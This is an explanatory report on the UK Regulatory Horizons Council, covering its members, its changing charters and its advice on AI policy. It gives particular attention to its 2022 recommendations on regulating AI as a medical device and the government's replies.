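# The UK Regulatory Horizons Council and its advice on regulating AI and other new technologies

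## How the Council is set up and how it chooses its subjects

The Regulatory Horizons Council, which began work in 2020, is a small committee of outside experts that advises the UK government on regulatory reform for new technology. Its members come mostly from universities and industry. They look for technologies that could bring large benefits but that existing rules block or fail to cover, and recommend changes. The Council's *About us* page counts standards, codes of conduct and best practice as regulation, along with law, and counts trials, guidance and the evaluation of existing rules as regulatory reform.

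The Council is an advisory committee and has no power to make or enforce rules. In the UK, Parliament passes Acts, also called primary legislation. Ministers run the departments that propose most of those Acts, and each regulator applies the rules in one field, such as aviation or medicines. The Council can collect evidence, bring people together, publish and recommend, but it cannot license a product, give orders to a regulator or put a bill before Parliament. Ministers may reject its advice.

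Much therefore depends on what a recommendation would require government to change. Lord Willetts, who chairs the office that now houses the Council, told a House of Lords committee in February 2026 that the obstacles range from one middle-ranking official's habitual reading of a phrase to a real barrier in an Act (Industry and Regulators Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). His example of a barrier in an Act was the Highway Act 1835, which bans carriages from pavements and so obstructs delivery robots. An official can change an interpretation fairly quickly, but changing an Act takes parliamentary time. The Council learned this early. Its minutes show that its first action point after a discussion with the minister Lord Callanan in November 2020 was to bear in mind how hard it is to find time for primary legislation.

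The government promised the Council in a 2019 white paper (a document setting out policy plans), *Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, because it worried that technology was moving faster than the rules. According to the press release *New expert group to boost UK innovation*, the Council's job was to make sure regulation "keeps pace with innovation" while still protecting the public. This is difficult because a regulator can also act too soon and stifle a technology that nobody yet understands. The Council had no sector of its own to police, so it could at least take a longer view of when to regulate.

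### Members

Nadhim Zahawi, then business minister, appointed Cathryn Ross as the first chair. Ross was an economist who ran regulatory affairs at the telecoms company BT and had earlier worked at the rail regulator and the Competition Commission. Five others joined her for the first meeting, in August 2020:

- Alastair Denniston, a consultant eye doctor in Birmingham
- Andy Greenfield, a geneticist at the Medical Research Council's Harwell Institute
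- Joyce Tait of the University of Edinburgh, who studies how innovation and its governance affect each other
- Matt Ridley, a member of the House of Lords
- Parag Vyas, director of the firm PV10 Consult

Christopher Hodges took over as chair in 2022. He is an emeritus professor of justice systems at Oxford who spent 25 years as a City of London lawyer, and he has written several books on getting firms and regulators to cooperate. Some of that thinking seems to show in the Council's discussions in June 2024, when members talked about moving regulators from a purely legal and economic outlook towards one that also draws on behavioural science. Two other members joined after the founding group: Graeme Malcolm, who founded the laser and quantum technology company M Squared, and Lucy Mason, a director at the consultancy Capgemini Invent who had earlier set up the government's Defence and Security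 Accelerator. Vyas left in November 2023.

Denniston is the member who matters most for AI. He leads a research group on AI in healthcare, helped to write international guidelines for clinical trials of AI systems, and has worked on standards for the diversity of their data. He also chairs a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, set up in 2025 by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices.

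The Council's web page is weak evidence of who serves now. In July 2026 it listed Hodges, Denniston, Greenfield, Malcolm, Mason and Tait, but it still had a register of interests from September 2023, and its list of the Council's duties came from a charter that the government had replaced in February. All six attended the September 2024 meeting, the last with published minutes. The Regulatory Innovation Office (2025) later named Denniston as a member in its report on its first year.

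People who know a technology well usually have a stake in it, and the minutes record some possible conflicts of interest. In January 2024 Mason reported that the government had approached Capgemini for consultancy on carrying out its review of space regulation, while the Council was running its own project alongside that review. She recused herself from discussing the bid and the project. At the same meeting Denniston declared that he was leading a bid for a public research grant whose funder had asked for proposals in line with the Council's priorities. The Council saw no conflict because it had not designed the scheme, would not pick the winners and publishes its priorities anyway.

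### From 542 innovations to four subjects

The Council's first programme of work started with a horizon scan, a systematic search for technologies likely to reach the market over the next ten years. The scan covered the whole economy and found 542 emerging innovations. Officials grouped and ranked these to produce a long-list of 31 possible subjects, which they then checked with government departments and outside experts and supplemented with desk research. The Regulatory Horizons Council's *Briefing Note* (2020) defines a priority area as one that has high potential economic, social and environmental benefit and that needs, or may need, regulatory reform to realise it.

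Experts at roundtables and interviews could also suggest "wildcards" that the scan had missed. One was 3D printing in manufacturing. Any department could also commission the Council directly.

At the August 2020 meeting members chose four subjects for a first "tranche" of about six months, and judgement played at least as large a part as ranking. They wanted subjects where the Council could add something, where the benefits would arrive in a reasonable time, and which would "resonate well with wider stakeholders, including the government of the day". Their reasons differed from subject to subject:

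- **Fusion energy.** Commercial plants were a long way off, but few organisations were involved and the rules were still open, so early advice could shape them.
- **Medical devices.** The pandemic had shown that regulators could approve devices faster than usual.
- **Drones.** The Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates UK airspace, was already working on them and had held encouraging talks with the Council.
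- **Genetic technologies.** A cross-government group on gene editing had commissioned the work, and the Council agreed that the field had large regulatory opportunities.

AI in health care narrowly missed selection for the first tranche. Members noted that the pandemic had exposed a particular gap around AI systems, including algorithms that keep updating, and they provisionally put the subject in the second tranche with space technology. Hydrogen fuel cells, batteries and "mobility as a service" (booking different kinds of transport through one platform) stayed on the list of possible later subjects.

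### From question to report

The Council next settled on what it called an "exam question" for each subject. Fusion had two. The more urgent was which regulator would oversee the Spherical Tokamak for Energy Production, a prototype power plant the UK was planning. The other was what a permanent set of rules for fusion should look like. For medical devices, the question was how reform could attract investment and encourage innovation while also improving safety.

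The Council gathered its evidence mainly by talking to people. The quantum project, one of the larger ones, involved around 50 stakeholders, with roundtables planned around the country's four quantum research hubs and a review of the field commissioned through Imperial College London. The Council preferred to put out ideas, test them and gather more evidence rather than hold one big consultation. It found dissent useful but aimed for consensus, and the chair would step in if members could not agree on a recommendation. The Council was worried by some of the opposition it met. On genetic technologies, members wanted to engage with campaigners who had good points about risk without giving publicity to people spreading false information, though telling the two apart depends heavily on judgement.

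Civil servants in the Council's secretariat prepare the draft reports, and members review them. The finished report goes to the government, which publishes it and then issues a formal response accepting or rejecting each recommendation. The main reports so far are:

- 2021: fusion energy
- 2021: medical devices
- 2021: genetic technologies
- 2021: drones
- 2022: *Closing the gap*, general advice on regulation that is friendly to innovation
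- 2022: neurotechnology, meaning devices that read or alter the activity of the nervous system
- 2022: AI as a medical device
- October 2023: robots and autonomous machines in agriculture, the product of a three-month "policy sprint"
- January 2024: how regulators can help innovative start-ups to grow
- 2024: quantum technologies

Three more projects were under way in the same period. The Council had a draft on space technologies by January 2024 and had agreed in September 2023 to study engineering biology, the design of organisms and biological parts for practical use. A report on "doing nothing", about using active monitoring to decide when to regulate, was close to final in November 2023. In July 2024 the Council discussed AI regulation as a possible new subject, if it could find a scope narrow enough to be useful to businesses. That September, members saw value in returning to AI in health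 care because the field had moved fast.

### Two charters

A charter sets out the Council's purpose and the government's obligations to it. The government replaced the original charter on 6 February 2026, and the new one differs most in who decides what the Council works on. The table compares the new charter with the July 2023 version of the original.

| | Earlier charter | Charter of February 2026 |
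|---|---|---|
| Work programme | "complete discretion to independently determine its work programme, methodologies and recommendations" | "The government will set the Council's work programme on an annual basis" |
| Relation to government | "independently, at arm's length from government" | "independently, subject to agreeing their work programme with the government" |
| Publication of reports | Aim of three months, "always publishing within six months" | Aim of three months, with no outer limit |
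| Government response | To every recommendation, with no deadline | To every recommendation, "within 3 months of receipt of advice" |
| Follow-up | The Council was to "monitor the government's progress" | The Regulatory Innovation Office answers for implementation |

Under the earlier charter of the Regulatory Horizons Council, ministers could issue a remit letter naming priority areas or limits of scope, and the Council had "complete discretion" only over what the letter left open. Much of its work also began as requests. Officials brought it the space and engineering biology projects, as the gene-editing group had done with its own in 2020. The Council could refuse such requests and fill the rest of its time as it saw fit. Under the 2026 text, the government sets the programme, although another clause refers to "agreeing" it, which implies some room to negotiate.

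The charter published by the Regulatory Horizons Council (2026) keeps some of the Council's independence. It still describes a committee "working independently of government" and giving "impartial, expert advice", and it lets members identify extra subjects outside the agreed programme. But it no longer mentions discretion over methods and recommendations, which had specifically protected members' freedom to reach unwelcome findings. That freedom now rests on the general wording about independence. The charter also drops the duties to scan the horizon and to report at least every 24 months.

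The new charter sets a deadline for the government to reply to the Council's recommendations, but no penalty for missing it. Members had discussed how to speed up these replies in September 2024. The loss of the Council's monitoring role fits less well with what members wanted, since in June 2024 they had stressed the importance of doing more to track what happened after publication. A government office now does this monitoring, so the government is tracking its own performance.

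### Inside the Regulatory Innovation Office

That office, the Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO), was a manifesto promise of the Labour government elected in July 2024. It opened within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in October 2024 to remove regulatory barriers to new technology, as the government announced in *Game-changing tech to reach the public faster as dedicated new unit launched*. The industry body techUK stresses in *What is the Regulatory Innovation Office and what is it not* that the RIO has no legal power over regulators. It works through advice, coordination and modest grants, and had about 25 staff in February 2026.

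Sources differ on when the Council moved into the Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO). Computer Weekly reported at the RIO's launch that the new office took in the Council's existing functions, while the Council's landing page dates the move to October 2025. The work probably moved first and the formal status followed, and the new charter then recorded the arrangement. RIO staff now act as the Council's secretariat. The RIO's *About us* page calls the Council "an independent expert committee that supports the RIO's objectives", though there is a slight tension between being independent and supporting the office's objectives. The same page still describes horizon scanning as part of the Council's work, so the Council may still do it even though it is no longer a duty.

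Lord Willetts became the RIO's chair in March 2025. Ministers choose its priorities, and the first four were space, engineering biology, drones and other autonomous technology, and AI in health care. The Council had already worked on all of these in some form. By February 2026 ministers had added robotics and the use of technology in defence, which Willetts linked to drones because robots, drones and undersea vehicles share much of their hardware and software. He said the Council had done some work on autonomy. The Council's other recent project concerns early-stage technologies for assisted reproduction, which might one day help people who cannot otherwise have children. The RIO wants a regulatory path in place by the time these technologies mature. The subject suits the Council's purpose and is close to the expertise of Greenfield, who sat for nine years on the board of the UK's fertility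 regulator.

### After the change of government in 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and began to reorganise Whitehall on his first full day in office, according to Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’ on first day* (2026). He abolished DSIT. Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* explains that science and innovation went to a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, which mentions neither the RIO nor the Council. The February charter names no department, so it could stay in force without amendment.

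The RIO, and with it the Council, appears to have moved to BIST, though the clearest evidence is small and not conclusive. The RIO had put £1.6 million into a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of new products and the rules for them, for meat grown from cells. *UK extends novel foods sandbox with new funding* (Grylls, 2026) reports that in December 2026 BIST paid to extend that sandbox to March 2028 and widen it to foods made by precision fermentation.

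In October 2026 the government also brought back the Better Regulation Executive, a central unit whose officials had helped to run the Council in 2020. It now answers to the Treasury and the prime minister's office, and must cut the administrative cost of regulation by a quarter (Business Quarter, *Government revives business regulation reform executive*, 2026). Ministers are also planning a Regulation for Growth Bill with powers to let firms test new products in controlled conditions. Willetts had argued for something similar in February. He said that the financial regulator can suspend rules inside its sandbox, but firms in most other sandboxes must still obey every rule they are there to test.

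## The Council's general advice on regulation and UK policy on AI

Most of the Regulatory Horizons Council's reports deal with a single technology, but the one that matters most for AI policy, *Closing the Gap* (2022), is about regulation in general. The government requested it in its 2021 innovation strategy to find out whether one set of high-level principles could guide the regulation of any innovation. The Council rejected that question and asked where practice falls short of such principles. Many bodies had already published them, and most of the people the Council spoke to agreed with them, but regulation still got in the way of new technology.

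### Six points for regulators

The Council's answer was six points for regulators and policymakers to work on, with 26 case studies from the UK and abroad.

The first is proportion between risks and benefits. In the summary edition, *Closing the gap* (2022), the Council lists what a regulator should know before it acts: how large the harm would be, whether it is permanent, whether money could compensate for it, who would suffer it, whether they could protect themselves, and how soon it might come. The regulator should also understand the chain of events that leads to the harm, or it may miss a cheap way to break the chain and choose a costly one. It should count the benefits its intervention might destroy and seriously consider doing nothing. A case study on forbearance (holding back from regulating) looks at Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the price of access to the last stretch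 of fibre network.

On ethics and public engagement, the Council asks regulators to admit that they make value judgements and to be open about the framework behind them, so that others can challenge it. It also asks them to consult more widely, because established firms know the regulators well and may want to keep newcomers out. One case study covers the public dialogue on mitochondrial replacement, a fertility treatment that uses part of a donor's egg to stop a mother passing on certain genetic diseases.

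On commercial considerations, the Council asks regulators to learn how a new product will attract investors and make money. It suggests a panel of investors with whom regulators could test ideas. It cites a Canadian example, an expert panel on investor issues set up by the body that oversaw the country's investment dealers.

Regulators should also consider alternatives to legislation, such as standards, guidance and sandboxes. The case studies include the sandbox service run by Ofgem, the energy regulator. A drawback of softer tools came up when the Council discussed the report in April 2022. Firms complained of "blue tape", meaning guidance that never went through Parliament but that they feel bound to follow because ignoring it could damage their reputation or cause trouble with the regulator.

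The Council warns against regulating too late as well as too early, since delay may leave investors stranded or lose the public's trust after someone is harmed. It recommends horizon scanning, testing rules against different scenarios, and reviewing them once they are in force. Its case studies include Japan's "agile governance" of self-driving cars.

The Council's sixth point is openness. It wants regulators to bring in outside skills and work with the firms they oversee, because people who are rewarded for knowing the right answer can be slow to learn a new one. It would accept a timely but imperfect decision if the regulator has a way to correct it later. One of its examples of openness is the Financial Conduct Authority's TechSprints, events where the regulator and outsiders work on technical problems together.

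The advice on proportionality is the easiest to use because a regulator could turn it into a checklist. Many of the recommendations are less specific and ask regulators to "consider" something or do more of it. Regulators have no legal duty even to reply to the Council, as its members noted in the month of publication.

In January 2024 the Council started a follow-up series to give more practical help. The Council's *Closing the Gap Series Overview* (2024) announced three pieces of work. One was the report on growing start-ups. Another, on balancing innovation with protection, appears to be the project on "doing nothing" under a new title. The third was to help regulators learn from failure without losing their expertise.

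### What 31 experts said about AI

The Council gathered views on AI before it wrote *Closing the Gap*. Between June and September 2020 it interviewed 31 experts, including some of its own members, using open questions about the future adapted from the oil company Shell. It published their answers anonymously, without fact-checking them, in *The Future of Technological Innovations and the role of Regulation* (2021).

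The interviewees saw AI as strategically important for the UK, and several worried about how to control it. One said that a machine cannot be liable, so the law should hold its maker to standards or rules on transparency. Others feared discrimination that would be hard to detect, with facial recognition as a high-risk example, or medical screening that nobody could explain. One wanted AI only ever to support the people making decisions, not replace them.

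An interviewee called AI "an exciting and scary prospect" and wanted to be in control of its development. In its own comments, the Council disagreed sharply, saying that such control was neither possible nor desirable. It preferred to watch for risks and keep the ability to act quickly.

The Council found automated systems "a particularly difficult area" for two reasons. Two algorithms may each behave reasonably but produce a bad result when they interact, leaving it unclear who is responsible. Systems may also keep learning, so a regulator may be happy with today's version but not with a later one. The Council thought this called for continuing human oversight and for principles that could change with experience. It also warned that focusing too much on the technologies themselves could hide the risks and benefits that appear when people use them.

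### The pro-innovation approach

A similar idea runs through the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the white paper that set out national policy in March 2023. The government proposed to regulate uses of AI and not the technology. A chatbot that handles customer requests for a clothes shop, for example, should not face the same rules as a similar one that helps to diagnose patients. Existing regulators would apply five principles within their own fields:

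- AI systems should work safely and reliably and be secure against attack.
- People should be able to find out when a system is in use and, as far as the risk requires, how it reaches its decisions.
- Systems should not discriminate unfairly or undermine anyone's legal rights.
- It should be clear who answers for a system at each stage, from design to use.
- People should be able to challenge a harmful decision and seek a remedy.

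The government did not plan a new AI regulator or, at first, a new law. The principles would have no legal force of their own. Ministers expected to give regulators a duty to have "due regard" to the principles later, when Parliament had time, unless monitoring showed that the system worked without such a duty. Central government would meanwhile monitor the whole system, keep a register of AI risks, scan for new developments and support a sandbox involving several regulators.

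Labour's 2024 manifesto went further and promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. More recent proposals focus on supervised testing. The government asked for evidence on an AI Growth Lab, a scheme for testing AI products under relaxed rules. Responsible AI UK (2026), a research network, submitted its members' views in January 2026. The UK government's *Regulation action plan progress report* (2026) calls the planned bill on testing new products the Regulating for Growth Bill. Neither proposal is a general AI law, and in late 2026 the UK still seems to rely mainly on its existing regulators.

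### How far the Council shaped the policy

The clearest reference to the Council in the white paper is a sentence where the government wrote that a principles-based approach is "in line with" *Closing the Gap* and three other works: its own Plan for Digital Regulation, the report of a taskforce on regulatory reform, and a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's Chief Scientific Adviser. This shows that the government agreed with the Council, but not that the Council influenced it. The plan and the taskforce's report both date from 2021, so the government already favoured this approach before *Closing the Gap* came out.

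When the UK government credited particular ideas, it tended to name sources other than the Council. It said that the five principles build on those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It credited the AI sandbox to Vallance and explained the larger central role by citing more than 130 responses to an earlier policy paper. The closest match with the Council's advice is on expertise. The Council had recommended that regulators share specialists in AI and data science, through a common panel if necessary, and the government asked in its consultation whether a pooled team of AI experts would help. But a shared team is a fairly obvious answer to a shortage of specialists, so the match is weak evidence that the Council influenced the government.

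The dates also make it less likely that *Closing the Gap* had a large influence on the UK's approach. Albert Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*, traces the approach to the policy paper of July 2022 and describes Vallance's report as later support for it. *Closing the Gap* came out only a month before the policy paper, although officials may have seen drafts earlier.

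The minutes of the Regulatory Horizons Council record contact with the people making the policy, but they don't show whether it affected the policy. In September 2022 members agreed to respond to the Office for AI's call for evidence on regulating AI, but later minutes do not mention a submission. By February 2023 some members had spoken to Vallance's team, and all of them wanted to be involved further. The team presented its general recommendations to the Council that April, after the white paper had been published.

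A firmer link came in 2025, when the government stated that the Council's "legislatively light" advice on medical AI fits the cross-sector approach. This too shows only that ministers found the advice compatible with a policy they already had. The Council probably helped make the case for the approach, but there is no good evidence that its advice changed the approach.

The Council had warned that principles were not enough. It found that regulators already had plenty of principles for good regulation and needed help putting them into practice. The main product of the government's white paper was five more principles. These are for AI systems rather than for regulation, but in both cases the hard part is getting someone to apply them.

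### Sector rules or general AI rules

The Council's own case for regulating AI by sector comes from its 2022 work on medical devices. One of its early findings that April was that there was "no gap for distinct regulator to fill". The member chairing the meeting recalled that a House of Lords committee had reached the same view some years before. People who gave evidence mostly wanted softer tools. Members compared the EU's "horizontal" model, where one set of AI rules covers many sectors, with the "vertical" model of the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates AI as part of its work on medical products.

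The Council favoured vertical regulation. It saw no reason to treat AI specially just because it is AI, and it worried that general AI rules would confuse the rules for medical devices. It reasoned that the harm from a wrong answer depends on the disease, the treatment and the doctor's role, which a medical regulator understands better than a general AI regulator would. If a second law applied to the same product, its maker might have to prove safety twice, under different definitions and with different evidence. In April 2022, members were already worried about health bodies separately asking firms the same questions.

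This is a good argument for medicine, which has an established regulator and laws that already cover software. It is harder to apply to a tool that sorts job applications. The UK government's white paper gives the example of a fictional recruitment firm whose software shortlists candidates and may discriminate against groups that employers have tended not to hire. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (for discrimination), the Information Commissioner's Office (for personal data) and an inspectorate for employment agencies all have a role. The government expected to encourage them to issue joint guidance on what the firm should tell people, how to check for bias and how candidates could challenge a decision.

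Joint guidance would help a firm that wants to comply, but the principles can still conflict. For example, checking whether the software is fair to an ethnic group may require sensitive data that privacy rules discourage the firm from collecting. The white paper leaves regulators to settle such conflicts. Coverage is also uneven. The inspectorate deals with agencies, so an employer that used the same software on its own applicants would fall outside its remit. Equality and data protection law would still apply, but no single body would be responsible for the tool as a whole.

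A central objection in the Ada Lovelace Institute's statement on the government's 2024 consultation response was that some areas have no dedicated regulator, including the workplace and the government's own use of AI in tax and benefits. The institute, a research body that studies data and AI, said the response proposed nothing to fill these gaps. It wanted binding law because voluntary commitments depend on the goodwill of powerful companies. Sanchez-Graells likewise argued that the approach "won't do", particularly for the public sector's own use of digital technology. This use is an awkward case for a policy built on sector regulators because the government itself is the user.

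General-purpose models are even harder to regulate. A foundation model, which developers train on a vast amount of data and can adapt to many tasks, may end up in a hiring tool, a bank's chatbot and a medical product at once. If the model has a fault, each regulator sees only the product in its own field. No regulator has a clear duty to examine the model itself, and the firm that built the hiring tool may be unable to. The government recognised that responsibility for these models was hard to assign, but it left liability as it was. It argued that it was too soon to decide and that putting too much responsibility on the developers of foundation models would hamper innovation.

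In its response to the white paper, the charitable foundation Carnegie UK (2023) called this "wait and see" approach "fundamentally flawed". It expected harms to become entrenched long before sector regulators had gathered enough evidence to act. The Council's advice on timing partly supports this objection, because it warns about acting too late as well as too early, whereas the government stressed the danger of legislating too early.

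The government replied that a new AI regulator would conflict with existing ones, and that fixed legal definitions would soon go out of date. Its central risk team could spot risks that no regulator covered and propose a change of remit or a specific law. Self-driving cars show that this can work. The old rules assumed a human driver, the government identified the gap, and Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. But in that case the transport department was clearly responsible for filling the gap. The plan also relied on regulators choosing to apply the principles, and some had told the government that they might lack the legal power to consider them.

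The sector approach is strongest where a capable regulator already covers the product, and weakest for general-purpose models. The Council faced a similar difficulty in August 2022, when members discussed how to govern neurotechnology, for which no part of government was clearly responsible. Some preferred to give one body stewardship of the whole field. They do not seem to have applied the same idea to AI.

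### Frontier and general-purpose AI

The Council does not appear to have published anything specifically on general-purpose AI or frontier AI (the most capable models). Its full report on AI concerns medical devices, and the 2020 interviews took place before general-purpose chatbots were widely used.

In February 2023 the Regulatory Horizons Council put AI on a list of subjects to monitor and discuss again in six months, alongside financial technology and the metaverse. That April, after an open letter called for a moratorium on training the most powerful AI models, members discussed whether to publish their own letter about it. They wondered whether it would have any value or "simply add to the noise", and put off the decision. The minutes of later meetings do not mention the Council's proposed letter again.

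## The 2022 report on AI as a medical device

In *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence as a Medical Device* (2022), the Regulatory Horizons Council asked how better regulation could help the UK lead in medical AI that is effective, safe and fair. The report's 15 recommendations are more specific than the advice in *Closing the Gap*, and several name the body that should act, so it is easier to check what the government did about them.

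### What AIaMD is and how it reaches patients

A medical device is any article, instrument or machine that people use to prevent, diagnose or treat illness, or to measure or alter the body for a health purpose. Software can be a medical device in its own right, and it is called AI as a medical device (AIaMD) if it uses AI. Most people who use the term mean software based on machine learning, which derives its rules from a large number of examples. A program that sorts a hospital's invoices is not a medical device, even if it uses AI, because it has no medical purpose.

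Many of these products analyse images. IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, was the first autonomous diagnostic system approved in the US. Other products estimate a patient's risk of a future illness, calculate insulin doses or mark up scans before radiotherapy.

The main law is the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which brought three EU directives into UK law. The MHRA oversees the market but does not normally assess devices itself. Manufacturers certify their own devices in the lowest risk class. For any other device, the manufacturer must go to an approved body, an organisation officially permitted to check devices against UK requirements. The approved body usually audits the manufacturer's quality management and reads some of its technical documents. The MHRA can demand to see this evidence, but in 2022 it did so only when it had a specific concern.

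A lot therefore depends on the risk class, and the MHRA wrote in its reform plan that the classes given to software under the 2002 rules did not match the risk to patients. Some software that needed an outside check may have gone on sale on its manufacturer's word alone.

A product that passes still needs a buyer. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether new technologies are worth using in the NHS, and each hospital has to decide whether the product suits its patients. The route to market may change, as the government proposed amendments to its Health Bill in September 2026 that would support a future licensing system for devices, according to Healthcare Today's *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled* (2026).

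### How the Council gathered its evidence

Alastair Denniston led the work, with support from Parag Vyas and a team of civil servants. They did a gap analysis, asking interviewees what was wrong with the existing system and what it would need to become a "minimum viable product", meaning a system with enough in place to make AIaMD safe, effective and fair. They also asked what more a "world-leading" system would need in order to give the UK an advantage over other countries. The team reviewed the rules in the US, Canada, Australia and the EU, and tested possible solutions in discussions that included UK and foreign regulators.

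The Council named 25 interviewees from regulators, the NHS, research charities, standards bodies and companies including Google Health and Microsoft Research. Two belonged to a patient group. Another 16 organisations, mostly device manufacturers such as Medtronic and Philips, attended an industry workshop.

Interviews are a sensible way to find out where people who know the system think it fails, and the interviewees broadly agreed. Almost all of them raised the shortage of regulatory staff. But interviews can't show how often AI devices harm patients or whether a proposed remedy would work. The Council did not say how many people held each view in most cases, and it did not estimate what its recommendations would cost. Some interviewees also had an interest in the result. Two MHRA officials gave interviews and then commented on a draft that called for more money for the MHRA, though they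 may well have been right that it was needed.

### Four problems with medical AI

The Council thought the existing law was largely adequate and that the main gap was in standards and guidance for applying it to AI. It identified four problems the guidance had to address.

An AI model can fit its training data so closely that it performs poorly in new settings, such as on images from another make of scanner. It may also learn to rely on features that aren't signs of disease. Researchers have found models that linked pneumonia with a type of X-ray machine common in intensive care, and others that linked skin cancer with surgical markings in photographs. Such a model can do well in tests but miss pneumonia in a patient whose X-ray came from an ordinary clinic.

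A model usually does worse for groups that are scarce in its training data. If they are also scarce in the test data, nobody can be sure how much worse. Adding more data does not always remove bias, because the labels may contain the prejudices of the doctors who wrote them.

Manufacturers often update software after approval, and some want models that keep learning from new patients. Such models could improve steadily, but they raise the Council's earlier concern again about later versions that nobody outside the firm has checked.

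If nobody can tell how a model reaches its answers, it is hard to predict where it will fail. The Council wanted more clinical evidence for such "black boxes" rather than a ban, since doctors have safely used many drugs without fully understanding how they work.

### An illustrative screening tool

A made-up example shows why the Council wanted AIaMD to be "safe for all" and not just "safe on average". Suppose a firm has built a tool that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It catches 96% of cases in a group that has 90% of all the cases, and 80% of cases in everyone else. For every 1,000 people with the disease, the results are:

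| | Cases | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 900 | 864 (96%) | 36 |
| Smaller group | 100 | 80 (80%) | 20 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 944 (94.4%) | 56 |

The tool detects 94.4% of cases overall, but it misses one in five in the smaller group, compared with one in 25 in the larger group. The smaller group accounts for more than a third of all missed cases.

A real test might not reveal this. If the firm tested the tool on 200 cases, only about 20 would come from the smaller group. If the tool caught 16 of those, its true detection rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from under 60% to over 90%.

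Whether the tool should go on sale depends on the minimum accuracy that counts as safe, which the Council did not set. If the minimum were 75%, the tool would pass in both groups. The Council would allow its sale despite the gap between them, because exact equality may be impossible and requiring it could keep every such device off the market. It would still expect the firm to keep trying to close the gap. If the minimum were 85%, the tool would fail in the smaller group despite its good average. The firm could retrain it on more images from that group or exclude the group from the tool's intended use. Exclusion would be safer but would leave those patients without the tool.

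### The government's reply

The Council published the report on 30 November 2022, according to the UK government's *Regulatory Horizons Council (RHC) publishes independent recommendations on the future regulation* (2022). In a letter that month, Grant Shapps (2022), then the business secretary, welcomed the report and agreed that the UK had a big opportunity, but he left it to the health department to respond to the recommendations.

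The full reply came on 10 March 2025, more than 27 months after publication and under a different government. By then generative AI was in wide use, and the health minister who signed the reply proposed a separate review of it. Under the three-month rule in the 2026 charter, the reply would have been due by the end of February 2023. The government had been similarly slow to respond to the Council's 2021 report on medical devices. The Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy (2021) sent a short letter that August, and the full response, the UK government's *Regulatory Horizons Council report on medical devices* (2023), followed 17 months later. The government was faster in 2026, when it accepted all 44 recommendations of the National Commission on AI in healthcare in less than four weeks (Robinson, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, 2026).

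In *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, Merron (2025) accepted all 15 recommendations, but five only "in principle". HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025) reported that the government had accepted all 15, without making this distinction.

| Theme | Recommendation | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 1. Long-term funding for the MHRA | In principle |
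| | 2. Training for regulators, firms and NHS staff | Accepted |
| Whole life of the product | 3. A "legislatively light" system that relies on standards and guidance | Accepted |
| | 4. Evidence on bias and on performance in new settings | Accepted |
| | 5. Information on how far users can interpret the outputs | Accepted |
| | 6. Earlier access, with more of the evidence gathered afterwards | Accepted |
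| | 7. Evidence that the device is safe in each local setting | In principle |
| | 8. Active monitoring as a condition of use | Accepted |
| | 9. Model updates inside secure NHS data systems | In principle |
| | 10. An agreed plan for faults and withdrawal | In principle |
| Openness | 11. Clear guidance for firms new to medical devices | Accepted |
| | 12. A public register of AIaMD | In principle |
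| | 13. More involvement of patients and the public | Accepted |
| International work | 14. UK leadership on common rules | Accepted |
| | 15. Reliance on foreign approvals | Accepted |

"Accepted" often meant that the government thought it was already doing what the Council wanted. The MHRA had announced a reform programme for medical software in September 2021 and published a detailed plan for it six weeks before the Council's report. Within two weeks of the report's publication, the law firm Osborne Clarke noted in *Regulatory Horizons Council makes recommendations to UK government* (2022) that much of the report echoed this plan and existing EU rules. The Council supported the programme and wanted the MHRA to have the money to finish it.

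### Money and staff

The Council's first recommendation was a long-term funding settlement for the MHRA, which had lost budget and experienced device staff just as leaving the EU gave it more to do. The Council also wanted someone with expertise in devices among the agency's top executives.

The government replied that it would continue to support "appropriate funding". It pointed to £1 million that the NHS AI Lab had given the MHRA in October 2023 for a pilot sandbox, the AI Airlock. The grant is useful, but the Council had asked for a long-term commitment. On training, Merron said the MHRA was expanding its capacity in AI "within existing resources". This weakens the government's acceptance of several other recommendations, because they depend on MHRA staff writing new guidance.

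### Before the tool goes into use

In its fourth recommendation, the Council wanted manufacturers to give their approved bodies more information, including the size and make-up of their datasets, the version of the model behind each result, and separate results by age, sex and ethnicity, even where the groups were too small for firm conclusions. If the smaller group in the retinal example were an ethnic minority, the firm would have to report the 80% as well as the 94.4%.

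The government accepted this but added no specific duty. It said that the 2002 Regulations already require a device to be safe for the people it is meant for, and that guidance on bias would follow. That guidance had not appeared by March 2025. Relying on guidance fits the Council's preference for a "legislatively light" system. The Council favoured such a system because regulators can update guidance faster than law, but it recognised that firms may dispute what guidance means and that only a court can settle the matter. Until the guidance exists, an approved body has to notice for itself that a device's average performance may hide poor performance for a particular group.

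The government took the same approach in its reply on interpretability. It said existing law already makes manufacturers consider what their users can understand, and promised guidance through an MHRA project called Glass Box.

The Council's proposal on early access could work against its advice on bias. The Council wanted some devices to reach patients sooner, including through provisional registration, while manufacturers were still collecting evidence. It limited this to cases where early use was safe, but accepted that a regulator might let a firm collect missing data on minority groups after launch. In the example, patients in the smaller group would then rely on the tool while the firm found out how well it worked for them. The government pointed to a pilot scheme for speeding up devices that meet an unmet need in the NHS, but did not mention provisional registration. *Learning From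 Experience and Finding the Right Balance* (Gilbert, 2023) had reported that the government was putting a similar idea on hold.

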